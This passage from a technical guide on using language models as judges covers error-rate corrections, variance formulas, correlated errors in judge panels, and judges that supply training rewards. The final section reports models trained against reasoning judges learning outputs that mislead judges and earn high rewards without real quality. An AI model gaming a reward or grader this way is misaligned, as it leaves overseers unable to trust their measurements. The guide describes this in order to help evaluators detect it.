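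The weight λ shrinks towards zero for a poor judge, so the estimate approaches the accuracy that people measured. In this example, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. It also requires labelled outputs from every candidate. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it stays valid when the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the test, provided the judge's error rates are stable. Fiedler's results are a good reason to check those error rates first.

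Checking only the sum of a judge's sensitivity and specificity can miss a difference in how it judges two models. When Mistral Large judged answers to mathematics questions, the sum was 1.40 for Gemma and 1.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be chance. But its sensitivity was clearly lower for Gemma (0.887 against 0.947). Although Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, using the same correction for both models put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6 points behind.

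### More questions, more answers or more verdicts

The variance of a benchmark score, which earlier had one term for the choice of questions and one for the candidate's runs, gains a third term when a judge does the grading. With n questions, K candidate answers per question and L verdicts per answer, it is

Var(score) = [V_q + V_r/K + V_j/(K · L)] / n

V_q is the variance between questions, V_r is the variance between a candidate's answers to the same question, and V_j is the variance between repeated verdicts on the same answer. For pass-or-fail verdicts, V_j is the average of a(1 − a), where a is the chance that the judge accepts a given answer. After writing a reasoning trace, the judge usually puts nearly all the probability on one score, so users have to estimate V_j from repeated runs rather than from the score probabilities in a single run.

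In this example, a test is scored from 0 to 10, with a V_q of 0.6 and a V_r of 0.3. A steady judge has a V_j of 0.1. A noisy judge, like the earlier one whose traces ended at 7 or 5, has a V_j of 0.96. The table gives the standard error of the average score.

| Design | Answers | Verdicts | Steady judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one answer, one verdict | 100 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
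| Four verdicts per answer | 100 | 400 | 0.096 | 0.107 |
| Four answers per question | 400 | 400 | 0.084 | 0.096 |
| 400 questions | 400 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.068 |

New questions reduce all three terms, so they are the best use of money where suitable ones exist. Next come new answers, each with its own verdict. Repeating verdicts pays mainly when the judge is noisy and answers are expensive, as with an agent that works for an hour on each task. For a fixed set of questions, the most economical number of verdicts per answer is about

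L ≈ √[(V_j / V_r) · (cost of an answer / cost of a verdict)]

If an answer costs ten times as much as a verdict, this gives about two verdicts for the steady judge and six for the noisy one. Extra verdicts help most on items where the judge's verdicts vary, as *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) also argues.

Measurements mostly support generating new answers rather than re-running the judge on the same ones. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses three reasoning models as judges, reports that generating new answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as re-running the judges. It therefore keeps the judges fixed and generates more answers.

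The formula leaves out a judge's general leniency or severity, an error that none of these designs reduces. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and score each other's answers from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, with one answer per question and one judge, the random variance of the average score was about 0.016. The variance between the judges' average scores was 0.339, about 21 times as large.

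Leniency doesn't affect a comparison if the judge is equally lenient to every candidate, but these judges were more lenient to some candidates than to others. Three different models came first depending on the judge, and Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge, despite coming last overall.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projects that three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another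 5%, at 120 times the cost.

Before a full test, a small pilot that varies the questions, judges, prompts and runs can show which of these causes the most variation in the results, but it cannot show which judge is right.

### What a panel of judges adds

Averaging over different judges reduces the effect of any one judge's leniency, but it removes only the errors that the judges don't share. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry roughly as much information as

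k_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1) · ρ]

independent judges. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 limits any panel to the equivalent of 2.5 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check e-commerce labels.

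| Panel | Error correlation | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | best judge 71.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, three judges, RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | average judge 92% |
| Hossain and colleagues, three judges, safety | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% | average judge 71% |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 | – | better than every single judge |

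The gains are small, and on the safety pairs the majority did worse than its average member. Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong at once. But human readers disagree on many of these questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

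Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between strong judges from one provider (0.40) and from several (0.42). Mixing strong and weak judges made the errors more independent but did not always make the panel more accurate. A panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three strong judges alone.

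Repeated runs of one judge make an even worse panel. On one dataset, the errors of Yang and colleagues' Qwen3 judges had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between runs, so five runs were worth about 1.05 independent runs. The smallest judge's accuracy on that dataset rose from 46.3% with one run to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

A user with labels can compare the panel with its best member and use the panel only if it does better. A user without labels can't tell which member is best, and a panel gives some protection against picking a bad one. In either case, several votes on one pair are not independent, just as several runs on one question are not. Hossain and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions. In 28% of the samples, a significance test on the pooled votes gave a significant result but a test on the pairs did not.

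### Judges that supply training rewards

A judge that passes a fixed test may still fail when it supplies rewards for training, because training changes the outputs it has to grade. Liu and colleagues trained judges to imitate a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and measured their agreement with it on 738 examples. They then used the judges to reward other models during reinforcement learning, and had the reference judge score the results.

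| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Reference judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | high |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while one almost 4 points lower seemed to succeed. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point on the test, but only the one trained on the reference judge's traces led to high scores. By the end of training, every judge gave high rewards to the models trained with it, so those rewards did not show which judges had failed.

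Models trained against the reasoning judges learned outputs that misled other judges too, so the reference judge's high scores were not a sign of real quality either. Training pushes a model towards outputs on which the judge's specificity, a term in the correction formula, is lowest, so error rates measured beforehand soon stop applying. Developers who use a judge this way need people to label fresh outputs at intervals during training, and should stop training if the rate of wrong acceptances rises.
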